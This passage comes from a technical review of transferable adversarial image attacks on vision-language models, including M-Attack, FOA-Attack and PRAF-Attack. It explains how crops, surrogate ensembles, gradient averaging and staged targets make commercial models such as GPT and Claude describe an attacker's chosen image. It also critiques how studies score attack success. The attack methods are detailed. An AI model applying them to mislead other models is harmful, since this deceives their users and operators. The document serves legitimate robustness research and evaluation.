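| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 14.5 | 28.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
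| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 12.3 | 24.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 11.4 | 22.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The strict rates are inferred from the published formula. Xie and colleagues call the Target column "targeted ASR", which would more naturally mean the share of answers that scored 1. If they calculated that share, the published rates of 11 to 15 percent on the last three models are correct as they stand.

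The reported results suggest that T is the mean score rather than the share of answers scoring 1. That share could be anything from 0 to F, but the mean can't be lower than half of F and is close to that minimum when almost no answer matches the target. Xie and colleagues tested five attacks on the two LLaVA models and GPT-4o, and in all 15 results T is between 51 and 60 percent of F. T is also never less than half of F on the other three victim models. Five different attacks would be unlikely to produce this pattern if T counted only the answers scoring 1.

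A later experiment also fits the low estimates. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran Chain of Attack with a budget of ε = 16 as a baseline for PRAF-Attack, which they introduced in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. By their similarity measure, Chain of Attack succeeded in 0.3 percent of cases on a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 and never on GPT-4o. The judge and the LLaVA version were different, so this is only supporting evidence.

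If the mean reading is right, Chain of Attack's advantage on LLaVA and GPT-4o comes almost entirely from answers that are wrong but unrelated to the target. Its lead over MF-ii in the Target column on the larger LLaVA model, 12.3 percent against 3.6 percent, would disappear. On UniDiffuser, its lead would grow from 4.2 to 7.9 points, because fewer of its successes are half-successes.

The ablation on UniDiffuser changes in a similar way. The strict rates are 81.6 percent for MF-ii, 82.5 with fused embeddings, 84.7 with a new caption at each step, and 89.5 with the push away from the clean pair. The caption chain now adds 2.2 points instead of 1.1, still less than half as much as the push. The gains roughly double because F hardly changes between versions, so every change in T counts twice.

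This also affects the comparison with the SGHA-Attack experiments, which used the same type of judge. In those experiments, Chain of Attack reached the target on LLaVA in 42.4 percent of cases and misled the model in 88.9 percent. A mean of this kind could not be lower than half of 88.9, or about 44.5, so Wang, Luo and colleagues probably counted only scores of 1. If so, their 72.1 percent on UniDiffuser with MF-ii should be compared with 81.6 percent, not 90.0. The disagreement on LLaVA would become larger, with 42.4 percent in one paper and less than 1 percent in the other, so differences in the surrogate would have to account for a wider gap.

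### Problems with the prompt and the tables

The judge's prompt contains a mistake. Xie and colleagues tell GPT-4 to assign a 1 if the generated text is roughly similar to "the actual generated text", which compares the answer with itself. They presumably meant the target text, and GPT-4 applied the rule that way in the six examples they publish. A different judge might not, so anyone who reuses the prompt should correct it.

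In the examples, GPT-4 also gives scores of 0.5 that the prompt does not allow. For the target "A bird is sitting on a silver truck", one victim model answered "A close up of a cat semi truck." GPT-4 gave this 0.5 for partial success because the truck was there but the bird was missing. For a target of three zebras standing in the grass, it gave a 1 to an answer about a group of zebras that mentioned neither the number nor the grass. The strict rate therefore depends on which objects GPT-4 treats as essential. The prompt also has no rule for an answer that combines the two scenes, such as the stuffed bear sitting in the water.

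The paper's tables probably contain other copied scores besides Chain of Attack's identical CLIP scores on GPT-4o and the smaller LLaVA model. Two weaker baselines, AttackBard and Mix.Attack, each repeat six of their own scores exactly across the two sizes of LLaVA. In all three cases the judge's success rates differ, so the victim models are very unlikely to have given the same answers. AttackBard also has the same score on UniDiffuser with the ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/32 encoders, although the ViT-L/14 score is at least six points lower in every other row. The strict rates don't use any of these CLIP scores, but the errors are a reason to treat small differences in the tables with caution.

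Xie and colleagues also don't report the judge's results for clean images. They use a caption from another model as the original text, so the judge could count a victim as fooled when it described a clean photograph correctly but mentioned different details. The Fool rate of the weakest attack on each victim is a rough upper limit for such errors, assuming that attacks don't make answers more accurate. The limit is 8.1 percent for SmallCap and 1.5 percent for the larger LLaVA model, so these errors can't explain much of the LLaVA model's 24.3 percent in the Fool column.

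### How much the cut-off matters

The papers on M-Attack and PRAF-Attack use nearly the same prompt for rating similarity. Scores of 0.3 to 0.5 mean the same general theme but different descriptions, 0.5 to 0.7 the same subject with missing details or another perspective, and 0.8 to 0.9 the same subject with highly related descriptions. For M-Attack, Li and colleagues count any score above 0.3 as a success, so an answer that shares only a general theme with the target can count. Wang and colleagues set the cut-off for PRAF-Attack at 0.5.

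Both groups also published success rates at other cut-offs, using 1,000 image pairs. The table gives them in percent.

| Cut-off | M-Attack on GPT-4o (Li and colleagues) | M-Attack on GPT-4o (PRAF-Attack paper) | M-Attack on GPT-5.4 | PRAF-Attack on GPT-4o | PRAF-Attack on GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8 | – | – | – | – |
| 0.4 | 61.4 | – | – | – | – |
| 0.5 | 61.4 | 68.1 | 23.0 | 92.5 | 60.8 |
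| 0.6 | 39.9 | 47.8 | 9.8 | 81.4 | 40.8 |
| 0.7 | 39.9 | 38.3 | 6.5 | 73.7 | 31.8 |
| 0.8 | 23.4 | 22.4 | 2.1 | 54.3 | 17.7 |
| 0.9 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 0.2 | 20.6 | 3.0 |

At equal cut-offs, the two papers' success rates for M-Attack on GPT-4o never differ by more than eight percentage points, and from 0.7 upwards they differ by less than two. This is good agreement, especially since the papers took their target images from different datasets. The results look like a failed replication only when each paper's own cut-off is used, which gives 86.8 percent in one and 68.1 percent in the other.

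Success rates from different papers are not always comparable, even at the same cut-off. Li and colleagues report a 2 percent success rate on GPT-4o for AdvDiffVLM, an older attack that uses a diffusion model. Wang and colleagues report 29.1 percent for the same attack with a stricter cut-off. A stricter cut-off can only lower the rate, so the two groups must have run the attack differently or tested it on pairs of very different difficulty.

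The cut-off also changes how robust a victim model looks and how far one attack outperforms another. M-Attack succeeds three times as often on GPT-4o as on GPT-5.4 at a cut-off of 0.5, and eleven times as often at 0.8. At 0.9 the ratio is 32, but the success rate on GPT-5.4 is only two images in 1,000. On GPT-4o, PRAF-Attack succeeds 1.4 times as often as M-Attack at 0.5, 2.4 times as often at 0.8 and 3.2 times as often at 0.9.

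Changing the threshold can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Claude 3.5, Li and colleagues found that AnyAttack, which generates perturbations with a pre-trained network, succeeded slightly more often than M-Attack at a threshold of 0.3 (21.1 percent against 19.4 percent). At 0.4, M-Attack was ahead, with 5.5 percent against 4.6 percent. These differences are small enough to be chance, but the drop from about 20 percent to about 5 percent is too large for that. It means that roughly three quarters of the successes on Claude 3.5 met the 0.3 threshold but not the 0.4 threshold.

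In Li and colleagues' results, each attack's success rate on each of the three victim models is the same at a cut-off of 0.4 as at 0.5, and the same at 0.6 as at 0.7. The judge apparently used only a few values on the scale. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.4 therefore lowers M-Attack's rate on GPT-4o by 25 percentage points, but raising it to 0.5 lowers it no further. When a judge uses so few values, the success rate can depend heavily on whether a score exactly at the cut-off counts as a success.

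Wang and colleagues also report the average similarity, which needs no cut-off and, unlike the CLIP score, has a baseline close to zero. Their version of Chain of Attack, which almost never succeeded, averaged between 0.01 and 0.03 on every victim. On its own, however, M-Attack's average of 0.26 on GPT-5.4 could come from a quarter of the answers matching the target perfectly or from all of them being vaguely related to it, and the success rates are needed to rule out both.

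### When keywords and judges disagree

In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested M-Attack-V2, an improved version of M-Attack, on newer commercial models. They kept the 0.3 cut-off and used GPT-6.1 Sol to judge both keywords and similarity. These are their results, in percent, with GPT-6.1 Sol also as the victim.

| Attack | At least a quarter of keywords | At least half | All keywords | Similarity above 0.3 |
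|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 15 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| AnyAttack | 49 | 29 | 5 | 19 |
| M-Attack | 46 | 30 | 6 | 40 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 70 | 48 | 16 | 61 |

AnyAttack and M-Attack succeed about equally often under keyword scoring, but M-Attack succeeds twice as often under similarity scoring. Although each rate comes from 100 image pairs, the 21-point difference in similarity scoring is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. AnyAttack's answers may more often mention the right object in the wrong scene, which would meet the keyword rule but fail the similarity test. Confirming this would require the answers themselves, since the published rates are not enough.

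The loosest keyword level also has a baseline well above zero. AttackVLM has almost no effect on GPT-6.1 Sol by the similarity measure, yet 15 percent of the answers match a quarter of the keywords. The same version of AttackVLM reached 8 percent on GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments. The rate may be higher now because newer models write longer answers, which have more chances to include a keyword, or because the new judge accepts looser synonyms.

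At the other extreme, requiring every keyword reveals differences between attacks that have nearly the same success rate by similarity. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, M-Attack-V2 succeeded in 97 percent of cases by similarity, but only 48 percent of the answers contained all the keywords. About half of the answers therefore counted as successes by similarity while missing at least one keyword.

Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the older victim models and GPT-6.1 Sol to judge the newer ones, which complicates comparisons between generations. M-Attack-V2's success rate was 99 percent on GPT-4o and 60 percent on GPT-6 Astra. The newer model is probably harder to mislead, but a stricter judge could account for part of the difference. In the table above, GPT-6.1 Sol also rated its own answers, and the paper has no second judge to check whether this affected the scores.

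Results also vary when the judge stays the same. For M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna, the paper reports success rates of 58, 72 and 76 percent in three experiments with what appear to be the same settings. On GPT-6 Astra, the rates are 60, 68 and 69 percent. The commercial victim models answered with their default random sampling, which could explain some of the variation. With 100 pairs, a rate near 60 percent has a standard error of about five points, so the 18-point range on GPT-6 Luna is surprisingly wide. A ten-point lead in a single run on these models is weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

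Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that keywords and judges only approximate whether an answer contains the target's meaning. Few papers measure how good the approximation is. Li and colleagues reviewed 20 percent of the keyword matches by hand but do not give an agreement rate. The crowdworkers' check of VLATTACK's results shows how poor the approximation can be for untargeted attacks.

### What a comparable report has to state

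Two success rates are comparable only if they were computed with the same scoring rule. A paper can make this comparison possible with little extra work by including the following.

- **The texts and the question.** A report should say whether the reference is the full target caption, a shortened one or the victim's own caption of the target image. It should also give the question and any length limit. Wang and colleagues, for example, asked for one sentence of at most 20 words, which leaves less room for a lucky keyword than an open question does.
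- **A count for each outcome.** Separate numbers for answers that match the target, the original, both or neither would make calculations like 2T − F unnecessary. A mean can accompany these counts but can't replace them.
- **Rates at several cut-offs.** These cost nothing once the judge has scored the answers. The report also has to say whether a score equal to the cut-off counts.
- **The judge and its prompt.** The exact model version matters, and the same judge should score every attack and victim in a comparison. Publishing the victims' answers would let other groups score them again after a commercial judge has changed or disappeared.
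- **Results for clean images.** Every measure needs this baseline, including judges and keywords. A second baseline with random noise of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from any disturbance of the image.
- **The number of pairs and runs.** For a rate near 50 percent, the standard error is about 5 points with 100 pairs and 1.6 with 1,000. Repeated runs are necessary as well when the victim's answers vary.
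- **Agreement with people.** A few hundred answers scored by both the judge and human readers, who don't know which attack produced them, would show how often the judge is wrong and whether its errors favour one attack.

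## M-Attack, which matches image crops and uses no text

Unlike Co-Attack, SGA and Chain of Attack, M-Attack uses no text to compute the change to the image. Like MF-ii, it moves the image towards a picture of the target, but it adds random crops and an ensemble of surrogate models. It transfers well to many VLMs that the older attacks hardly affect, so an attack can succeed without text guidance. Few experiments test whether adding text would make M-Attack stronger.

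### One step of M-Attack

At each step, M-Attack cuts a random rectangle out of the adversarial image, covering between half and all of it, and enlarges the rectangle to full size. It then compares the result with a random crop of the target photograph. Let y be that photograph, f₁ to f_M the surrogates' image encoders, and r and r′ the two random crops. The attacker takes one sign step, as in PGD, to raise

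(1/M) · Σⱼ fⱼ(r(x + δ)) · fⱼ(r′(y)),  subject to  |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The next step uses two new random crops, so M-Attack is not chained.

Li and colleagues developed this method after studying failed attacks. The perturbations in those attacks were spread almost evenly over the image, and the victim models' descriptions often included words like "blurry" or "abstract". On Gemini 2.0, such vague answers made up 45 to 76 percent of the failures, depending on the attack. Cropping confines each update to part of the image. Pixels near the centre fall inside most crops, so the perturbation builds up there. Li and colleagues argue that it comes to contain recognisable details of the target.

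Cropping may also help for a simpler reason. These encoders divide an image into a fixed grid of square patches, and a crop shifts and stretches the image relative to the grid. Because the position changes at every step, the attack gains little from a pattern that works only in one exact position. Li and colleagues found that rotating or shifting the image also worked fairly well, while random colour changes did much worse, as both explanations predict.

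Without crops, the finished image was more similar to the target on the surrogate models but misled the victim models least often. AttackVLM's caption objective also produced higher similarity on the surrogate but worse transfer, so attacks can overfit to a surrogate with image targets as well as text targets.

### What the crops and the ensemble contribute

The original experiments used 100 image pairs, 300 steps and a budget of ε = 16. An answer counted as a success if the judge's similarity score was above 0.3. The surrogates were three CLIP models: ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 from OpenAI, and a larger ViT-g/14 trained on the public LAION data. The number after the slash is the patch width in pixels. The rates are percentages. The victim models are now old, so the differences between rows matter more than the rates themselves.

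| Version | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three surrogates, crops of 50 to 100 percent | 95 | 78 | 26 |
| Crops of 10 to 90 percent | 90 | 81 | 12 |
| Crops of 10 to 40 percent | 57 | 63 | 0 |
| Without ViT-B/32 | 91 | 81 | 3 |
| Without ViT-B/16 | 85 | 76 | 17 |
| Without ViT-g/14 | 66 | 39 | 17 |

Small crops work poorly, probably because many of them miss the main object. Cropping the target image makes little difference, but most attacks fail if the adversarial image isn't cropped. Replacing the ensemble with a single model lowers the success rate by about 40 percent.

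How much each surrogate matters also depends on the victim model. Leaving out ViT-g/14 halves the success rate on Gemini 2.0. Leaving out ViT-B/32 has no clear effect on Gemini 2.0 but nearly eliminates success on Claude 3.5. The three surrogates differ in size, patch width and, in one case, training data, so they share fewer quirks for the perturbation to exploit than the near-identical classifiers in Gupta and colleagues' ensembles.

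M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o rose from 26 percent at ε = 4 to 82 percent at ε = 8 and 95 percent at ε = 16. The perturbation budget mattered much less for Chain of Attack, whose scores hardly rose between ε = 8 and ε = 32.

### Why successive crops pull in different directions

In *M-Attack-V2*, Zhao, Li and colleagues from the same research group compared the gradients that M-Attack computes from different crops of one image and found them nearly orthogonal. Their cosine similarity falls below 0.1 when the overlap between two crops is less than 0.8, as it is for most pairs. If overlap means shared area divided by combined area, and crop sizes are spread evenly between half and all of the image, about 45 percent of pairs differ too much in size to reach an overlap of 0.8. Differences in position rule out many more.

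If gradient entries are normally distributed, two gradients with a similarity of 0.1 agree in sign on only about 53 percent of pixel values. A step that helps match one crop therefore does little to help match the next.

Zhao, Li and colleagues give two reasons why M-Attack's gradients disagree from step to step. First, the encoder divides the image into patches, so a small shift changes which pixels share a patch, and the sharp spikes in the gradient move with it. Second, M-Attack draws new crops of both the adversarial image and the target at every step. Cropping the adversarial image changes how its pixels reach the encoder, but cropping the target changes what the attack is trying to match, which causes part of the disagreement.

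Near-orthogonal gradients are not necessarily a fault, because variety among the crops stops the perturbation from overfitting to one view of the image. Identical gradients would bring that overfitting back. M-Attack-V2 keeps the variety but averages the gradients from several crops before it changes the image.

### The averaging argument

Let g₁ to g_K be the gradients from K random crops of the current image, μ their expected value, and σ² the average squared distance of a single gradient from μ. The residual gₖ − μ is the part that depends on the particular crop. If ρ is the average correlation between the residuals of two crops, the mean gradient ĝ satisfies

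E‖ĝ − μ‖² ≤ σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ².

Averaging shrinks the first term but not the second, because it can't remove an error that all the crops share. With K = 10 and ρ = 0, the bound is σ²/10. With ρ = 0.2, it is 0.1σ² + 0.9 × 0.2σ² = 0.28σ².

| Crops averaged | Variance, ρ = 0 | Variance, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | σ² |
| 10 | 0.10σ² | 0.28σ² |
| 40 | 0.025σ² | 0.22σ² |

At ρ = 0.2, quadrupling the computation from 10 crops to 40 removes only about a fifth of the remaining variance.

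The published proof has a small gap. It multiplies the average correlation by the average size of the residuals, which can give too low a value if large residuals tend to be more correlated. Defining ρ as the average inner product of two residuals, divided by σ², closes the gap and turns the bound into an equality.

The measured similarities suggest that ρ is nearer to 0 than to 0.2 for most pairs of crops, since correlated residuals would make the gradients more similar. Suppose the similarity is exactly 0.1 and the residuals are uncorrelated. The shared part μ, which is the direction that suits crops in general, then accounts for a tenth of each gradient's squared length. Averaging ten gradients more than doubles the cosine similarity with μ, from √0.1, or 0.32, for a single gradient to √(0.1/0.19), or 0.73, for the mean.

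This argument concerns only the surrogates, and a steadier gradient can improve the attack on them while making it transfer worse. The ablations are therefore more informative than the bound. Using one crop instead of ten lowered success from 68 to 57 percent on GPT-6 Astra and from 58 to 44 percent on GPT-6 Luna. Increasing the number of crops from 5 to 40 raised success from 62 to 70 percent on GPT-6 Astra and from 60 to 70 percent on GPT-6.1 Sol, but had no consistent effect on GPT-6 Luna.

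### Auxiliary targets and momentum

M-Attack crops the target heavily, so if the target shows a dog on a beach, a half-size crop may contain mostly sand. M-Attack-V2 instead crops the target only slightly and adds two auxiliary targets, the COCO photographs whose CLIP image embeddings are closest to the target's, perhaps two other dogs on beaches. The adversarial image has to resemble all three, with less weight on the added pair. Zhao, Li and colleagues support this change with upper limits on how far the goal can drift, which are Lα for M-Attack and Lα̃ + δ for M-Attack-V2. L limits how fast the encoder's output changes, α and α̃ measure how much each method alters a target picture, and δ is the distance from the auxiliary embeddings to the target's. The second limit is lower only if the added photographs are close enough to the target, and a lower limit doesn't guarantee less drift. In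 the ablation, removing both the auxiliary targets and the averaging lowered success by 19 points on GPT-6 Astra and 26 on GPT-6 Luna, while removing only the averaging lowered it by 11 and 14.

With momentum, each update uses a running average of gradients from the current and earlier steps. Each gradient counts for 90 percent as much as the one after it, so a gradient from ten steps ago still has about 35 percent of its original weight. Earlier gradients came from other crops, so momentum averages over more crops with little extra computation, though those gradients were computed for a slightly different image. The update also divides each pixel's value by a running measure of its past gradients, so a few large gradients can't dominate. Removing momentum lowered success by 12 points on GPT-6 Luna but raised it by 2 on GPT-6 Astra. Repeated runs on GPT-6 Luna differ by up to 18 points, so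 the benefit is uncertain.

### Results on current models

The October 2026 version of the paper tests both attacks on commercial models with ε = 16, 300 steps and 100 image pairs. The cut-off is again 0.3, and GPT-6.1 Sol is the judge. A second experiment repeats the comparison with 1,000 pairs on every model except Claude Sonnet 5.5. All figures are success rates in percent.

| Victim | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
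|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40 | 61 | 26 | 52 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 60 | 28 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24 | 76 | 32 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | 97 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88 | 95 | 72 | 88 |
| Grok 4.7 | 95 | 98 | 87 | 97 |

Rates are lower almost everywhere with 1,000 pairs than with 100, so the 100 pairs were probably somewhat easy. On the larger sample, M-Attack-V2 still leads by 25 points on GPT-6 Astra and 26 on GPT-6.1 Sol, far more than chance would explain.

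Part of M-Attack-V2's lead comes from an extra surrogate, since it uses four CLIP models and M-Attack uses three. Without the averaging and the auxiliary targets, M-Attack-V2 still reached 49 percent on GPT-6 Astra, compared with M-Attack's 40 percent in the main test. The two results come from separate runs of 100 pairs, so the nine-point difference is only a rough guide to what the fourth surrogate and the momentum add.

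M-Attack-V2 also does much more computation per step. According to Zhao, Li and colleagues, 100 steps of it beat 500 steps of M-Attack, but each of the 100 processes ten crops. By the paper's formula for computation, a step with ten crops and two auxiliary targets takes 10 × (3 + 2)/3, or about 17, times the arithmetic of a step with one crop and one target. The paper reports only 9.4 percent more running time, but that figure is for two crops. A comparison with equal computation would show how much of the gain comes from the better gradient rather than the extra arithmetic.

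People can sometimes see the changes at ε = 16. When participants looked for altered images, they identified 42 percent of M-Attack-V2's images and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the clean ones. At ε = 8, they identified 27 percent, and M-Attack-V2 still succeeded on 44 to 51 percent of pairs on the three GPT-6 models, compared with 12 to 23 percent for M-Attack.

M-Attack's perturbations survive JPEG compression much better than those of MF-ii and Chain of Attack did on BLIP-2. On GPT-4o, M-Attack still succeeded on 91 percent of images after compression at quality 75, and M-Attack-V2 on 97 percent. This may be partly because the perturbation budget is larger, and partly because the constant resizing during the attack favours patterns that don't depend on exact pixel values. DiffPure is a more effective defence than JPEG compression. At its stronger setting, it cut the success rate of both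 attacks to 8 percent or less on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5.

### Open models and FOA-Attack's patch matching

Zhao, Li and colleagues found that M-Attack also works on recent open models. It succeeded on 94 percent of pairs with Qwen3.5-9B and 91 percent with InternVL3.5-8B, well above its rates on the GPT-6 family.

*Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) makes a wider comparison on open models and introduces FOA-Attack, which extends M-Attack by matching patches as well as whole images. This suits victim models such as LLaVA, which receive patch vectors instead of CLIP's single embedding. FOA-Attack groups each image's patch vectors into three or five clusters, then matches the cluster centres of the adversarial image to those of the target so that the total weighted distance is as small as possible. The distance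 between two centres is 1 minus their cosine similarity, and a centre's weight can be divided among several matches. The attack then reduces this total along with the usual distance between whole-image embeddings. It also gives more weight to surrogate models on which progress is slow.

Jia and colleagues used ε = 16, 300 steps, 1,000 pairs and a stricter cut-off of 0.5. Here, AttackVLM means plain matching to a target image with one surrogate, the LAION-trained CLIP model. The figures are success rates in percent.

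| Victim | AttackVLM | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 46.3 | 68.3 | 79.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion parameters | 47.1 | 67.1 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 26.1 | 52.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 14.0 | 38.6 | 52.4 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 15.7 | 23.0 | 38.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 11.6 | 21.3 | 35.3 |

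FOA-Attack leads M-Attack by 11 to 18 points, but if it fails with three clusters, it runs again with five. In a test on GPT-4o with 100 images, M-Attack succeeded on 73, and FOA-Attack succeeded on 76 after its first attempt and 81 after both. The total running times were 90, 113 and 217 minutes, respectively. Most of the eight-point lead came from the retry. The paper doesn't specify whether "fails" refers to the victim's answer. If it does, the retry uses information that a transfer attacker doesn't have. Zhao, Li and colleagues tested FOA-Attack's released images on five newer victims with 1,000 pairs. FOA-Attack led M-Attack by four to eight points on four of them and trailed by eight on GPT-6 Luna.

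*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) extends the patch matching further. It varies visual conditions, including brightness and colour, during the attack and no longer requires all the patch content to find a match.

The AttackVLM results make it unclear how much the crops help. M-Attack is ahead in both papers, but its lead on GPT-4o is about 21 points in one and 93 in the other. Jia and colleagues measured 39.7 percent for this version of AttackVLM and 60.3 percent for M-Attack. Li and colleagues had measured 2 percent and 95 percent with a looser cut-off, which should have raised both rates. Li and colleagues' AttackVLM runs may have gone wrong, or the two groups may have set the attack up differently. Jia and colleagues' keyword results for AttackVLM don't help explain the difference, because they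 are identical to those of Li and colleagues and were probably copied.

### Is text guidance needed?

M-Attack shows that an attack can succeed without a caption. But it also differs from Chain of Attack in several other ways, so its results don't show that captions are useless.

| | Chain of Attack | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A target caption and a new caption at every step | None |
| Target picture | Generated from the caption | A photograph |
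| Surrogates | One CLIP model | Three CLIP models |
| Random crops | No | Yes |
| Budget | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
| Steps | 100 | 300 |

Chain of Attack has a near-zero success rate in later tests against M-Attack, but M-Attack's crops and ensemble could explain the gap on their own. In retrieval, too, resizing images helped SGA more than adding captions.

M-Attack isn't entirely free of language either, since CLIP encoders learn from captions. Zhao, Li and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 with different pairs of encoders, including two DINOv2 models, which learn from images alone. They intended the test only to choose surrogates, but it also bears on how much the attack depends on language. The table gives success rates in percent for 100 image pairs, with a cut-off of 0.3.

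| Surrogates | Patch width | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two DINOv2 models | 14 | 91 | 81 | 5 |
| Two CLIP models | 14 | 94 | 92 | 6 |
| Two CLIP models | 16 | 96 | 91 | 16 |
| Two CLIP models | 32 | 79 | 59 | 70 |

Against GPT-4o, encoders trained without captions did nearly as well as CLIP encoders with the same patch width. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the CLIP encoders did 11 points better, which may be a benefit of language training. Claude 3.7 resisted attacks from both pairs of encoders with 14-pixel patches, so patch width seems to matter far more for that model than whether the surrogates were trained on text. The attacks that used caption-free encoders still relied on language training in one way, because CLIP selected the auxiliary photographs.

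Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, introduced MPCAttack, which does use captions and so provides a closer comparison. It combines CLIP, DINOv2 and the small VLM InternVL3-1B, which captions the clean image and the target once. The attack then blends each caption's embedding with the corresponding image embedding, much as Chain of Attack does. An intermediate blend transferred best, which suggests that the captions help. But M-Attack-V2, which uses no captions, did better than MPCAttack when Zhao, Li and colleagues ran it with the same five surrogates, budget and number of steps. It succeeded on 74 percent of pairs on GPT-6 Astra, 62 percent on GPT-6.1 Sol and 81 percent on GPT-6 Luna, compared with 48, 38 and 49 percent for MPCAttack. On the other three commercial models, both attacks reached at least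 98 percent. Better use of images can therefore matter more than captions, though adding captions might also improve M-Attack-V2.

Text-guided attacks beat M-Attack in some comparisons. When Wang, Luo and colleagues tested SGHA-Attack, they found that M-Attack reached the target in 23.1 percent of cases on UniDiffuser and 11.1 percent on LLaVA, compared with 48.2 and 27.6 percent for MF-it. The likely reason is the surrogate. UniDiffuser's input includes the embedding from one particular CLIP model, so an attack that concentrates on that encoder has an advantage over one that uses several encoders and many crops. M-Attack does better than text-guided attacks on unfamiliar encoders. SGHA-Attack, which uses captions and did very well on LLaVA, reached at most 4 percent on the six commercial models that Zhao, Li and colleagues tested, even with ε = 16 and three surrogates. They had to replace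 its generated pictures with the target photograph because the originals were unavailable, so this result may understate its strength.

The most direct evidence that text helps comes from O-Attack, presented in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). O-Attack uses the same three surrogates as M-Attack. It matches the adversarial image to both the target photograph and a set of GPT-written captions, using several late layers of each encoder instead of only the last. It also switches off random parts of the surrogates during the attack and penalises solutions that work much better on one surrogate than on another. Its average success rate on ten commercial models was 77.1 percent, against 36.2 percent for M-Attack and 44.0 percent for FOA-Attack.

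When Nie and colleagues removed the text guidance from O-Attack, average success fell to 64.2 percent. If that average covers the same ten models, text adds about 13 points, and the version without it still beats M-Attack by 28. Captions can therefore help even a strong attack, but they account for less than a third of O-Attack's lead over M-Attack. The captions stay fixed throughout the attack, so the result supports using text as an additional target but does not show whether updating the caption as the image changes would help.

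## PRAF-Attack, which moves from coarse to fine targets

PRAF-Attack replaces Chain of Attack's changing caption with a changing picture. The attacker first matches a coarse version of the target photograph, then a finer one, and finally the photograph itself. Wang and colleagues, who published the attack in May 2026, report that it succeeded more often than seven earlier attacks on each of the twelve victim models they tested. Their ablation suggests that matching the surrogates' intermediate layers contributes most to this improvement, and that the staged targets contribute only a small part.

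### The staged target

The attack runs in three stages of 100 steps each, with a budget of ε = 16. It uses M-Attack's random crops and three CLIP surrogates, and adds DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B as surrogates. In the first stage, the attacker shrinks the target to 56 by 56 pixels and enlarges it back to 224 by 224, so each remaining pixel becomes a block of 16 pixels. The second stage does the same with 112 by 112 pixels, and the third uses the full 224 by 224 target.

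Wang and colleagues want to keep the early steps from fitting fine detail, which different encoders may represent differently. The adversarial image should already match the target's general layout by the time the attack introduces that detail.

The stages of PRAF-Attack depend less on one another than the steps of Chain of Attack do. In Chain of Attack, each caption describes the unfinished adversarial image, so the attacker can't know it in advance. In PRAF-Attack, all three targets come from the original photograph on a fixed schedule, so the attacker could prepare them before the first step. Only the adversarial image carries over from one stage to the next.

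The explanation about fine detail is also open to doubt. Wang and colleagues tried nine combinations of methods for shrinking and enlarging the target. The best was nearest-neighbour in both directions, which copies pixels without blending them and so leaves hard edges between the blocks. The coarse target therefore still contains fine detail, although that detail is artificial. Smoother methods remove more detail but worked less well. Perhaps the stages help because three versions of the target are harder to overfit than one. Running the stages in reverse order would help separate the two explanations, but the paper does not include this test.

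### The loss

Let yₘ be the target at stage m and f₁ to f_N the surrogates' final image embeddings, scaled to length 1. Leaving out the crops, the attacker minimises

L = 1 − (1/N) · Σⱼ fⱼ(x + δ) · fⱼ(yₘ) + Σ (0.5 · A + 1.5 · B),

where the second sum runs over the chosen intermediate layers. At each of these layers, the encoder has one vector that summarises the whole image and one for each patch. A is 1 minus the similarity between the two images' summary vectors, and B is 1 minus the average similarity of selected patch vectors. Each chosen layer has a total weight of 2, twice that of the final embeddings.

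The layer terms are meant to prevent overfitting to the final embedding. To choose the layers, the attacker computes two gradients for each candidate layer. One would bring the layer's average patch vector closer to the target's, and the other would do the same for the final embeddings. The attacker ranks the layers by the cosine similarity of the two gradients. If the final embeddings give the gradient (0.4, −0.1, 0.2), a layer with gradient (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) scores 0.93 and a layer with gradient (−0.1, 0.3, 0.2) scores −0.17. The attack uses the layers ranked first, third and fifth because adjacent layers tend to contain much the same information.

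Wang and colleagues choose the layers again at the start of every stage. But their formulas always compute the gradients from the unaltered image and the full-resolution target, which stay the same throughout. The selected layers should therefore be the same at every stage, apart from differences caused by any randomness in the crops.

The patch term compares patches in the same position and keeps the 60 percent of pairs that are most alike. Without this filter, the attack would also match unrelated regions, because the clean image and the target usually have different layouts. FOA-Attack handles the same problem by matching patch content across positions, but it takes 245 seconds per image, while PRAF-Attack takes 109.

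### Results at the default cut-off

The comparison uses 1,000 image pairs, with clean images from a 2017 attack competition and target photographs from COCO. An attack succeeds if the judge's similarity score is above 0.5. The table gives success rates in percent, with the six open models first.

| Victim | Chain of Attack | AnyAttack | AdvDiffVLM | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | PRAF-Attack |
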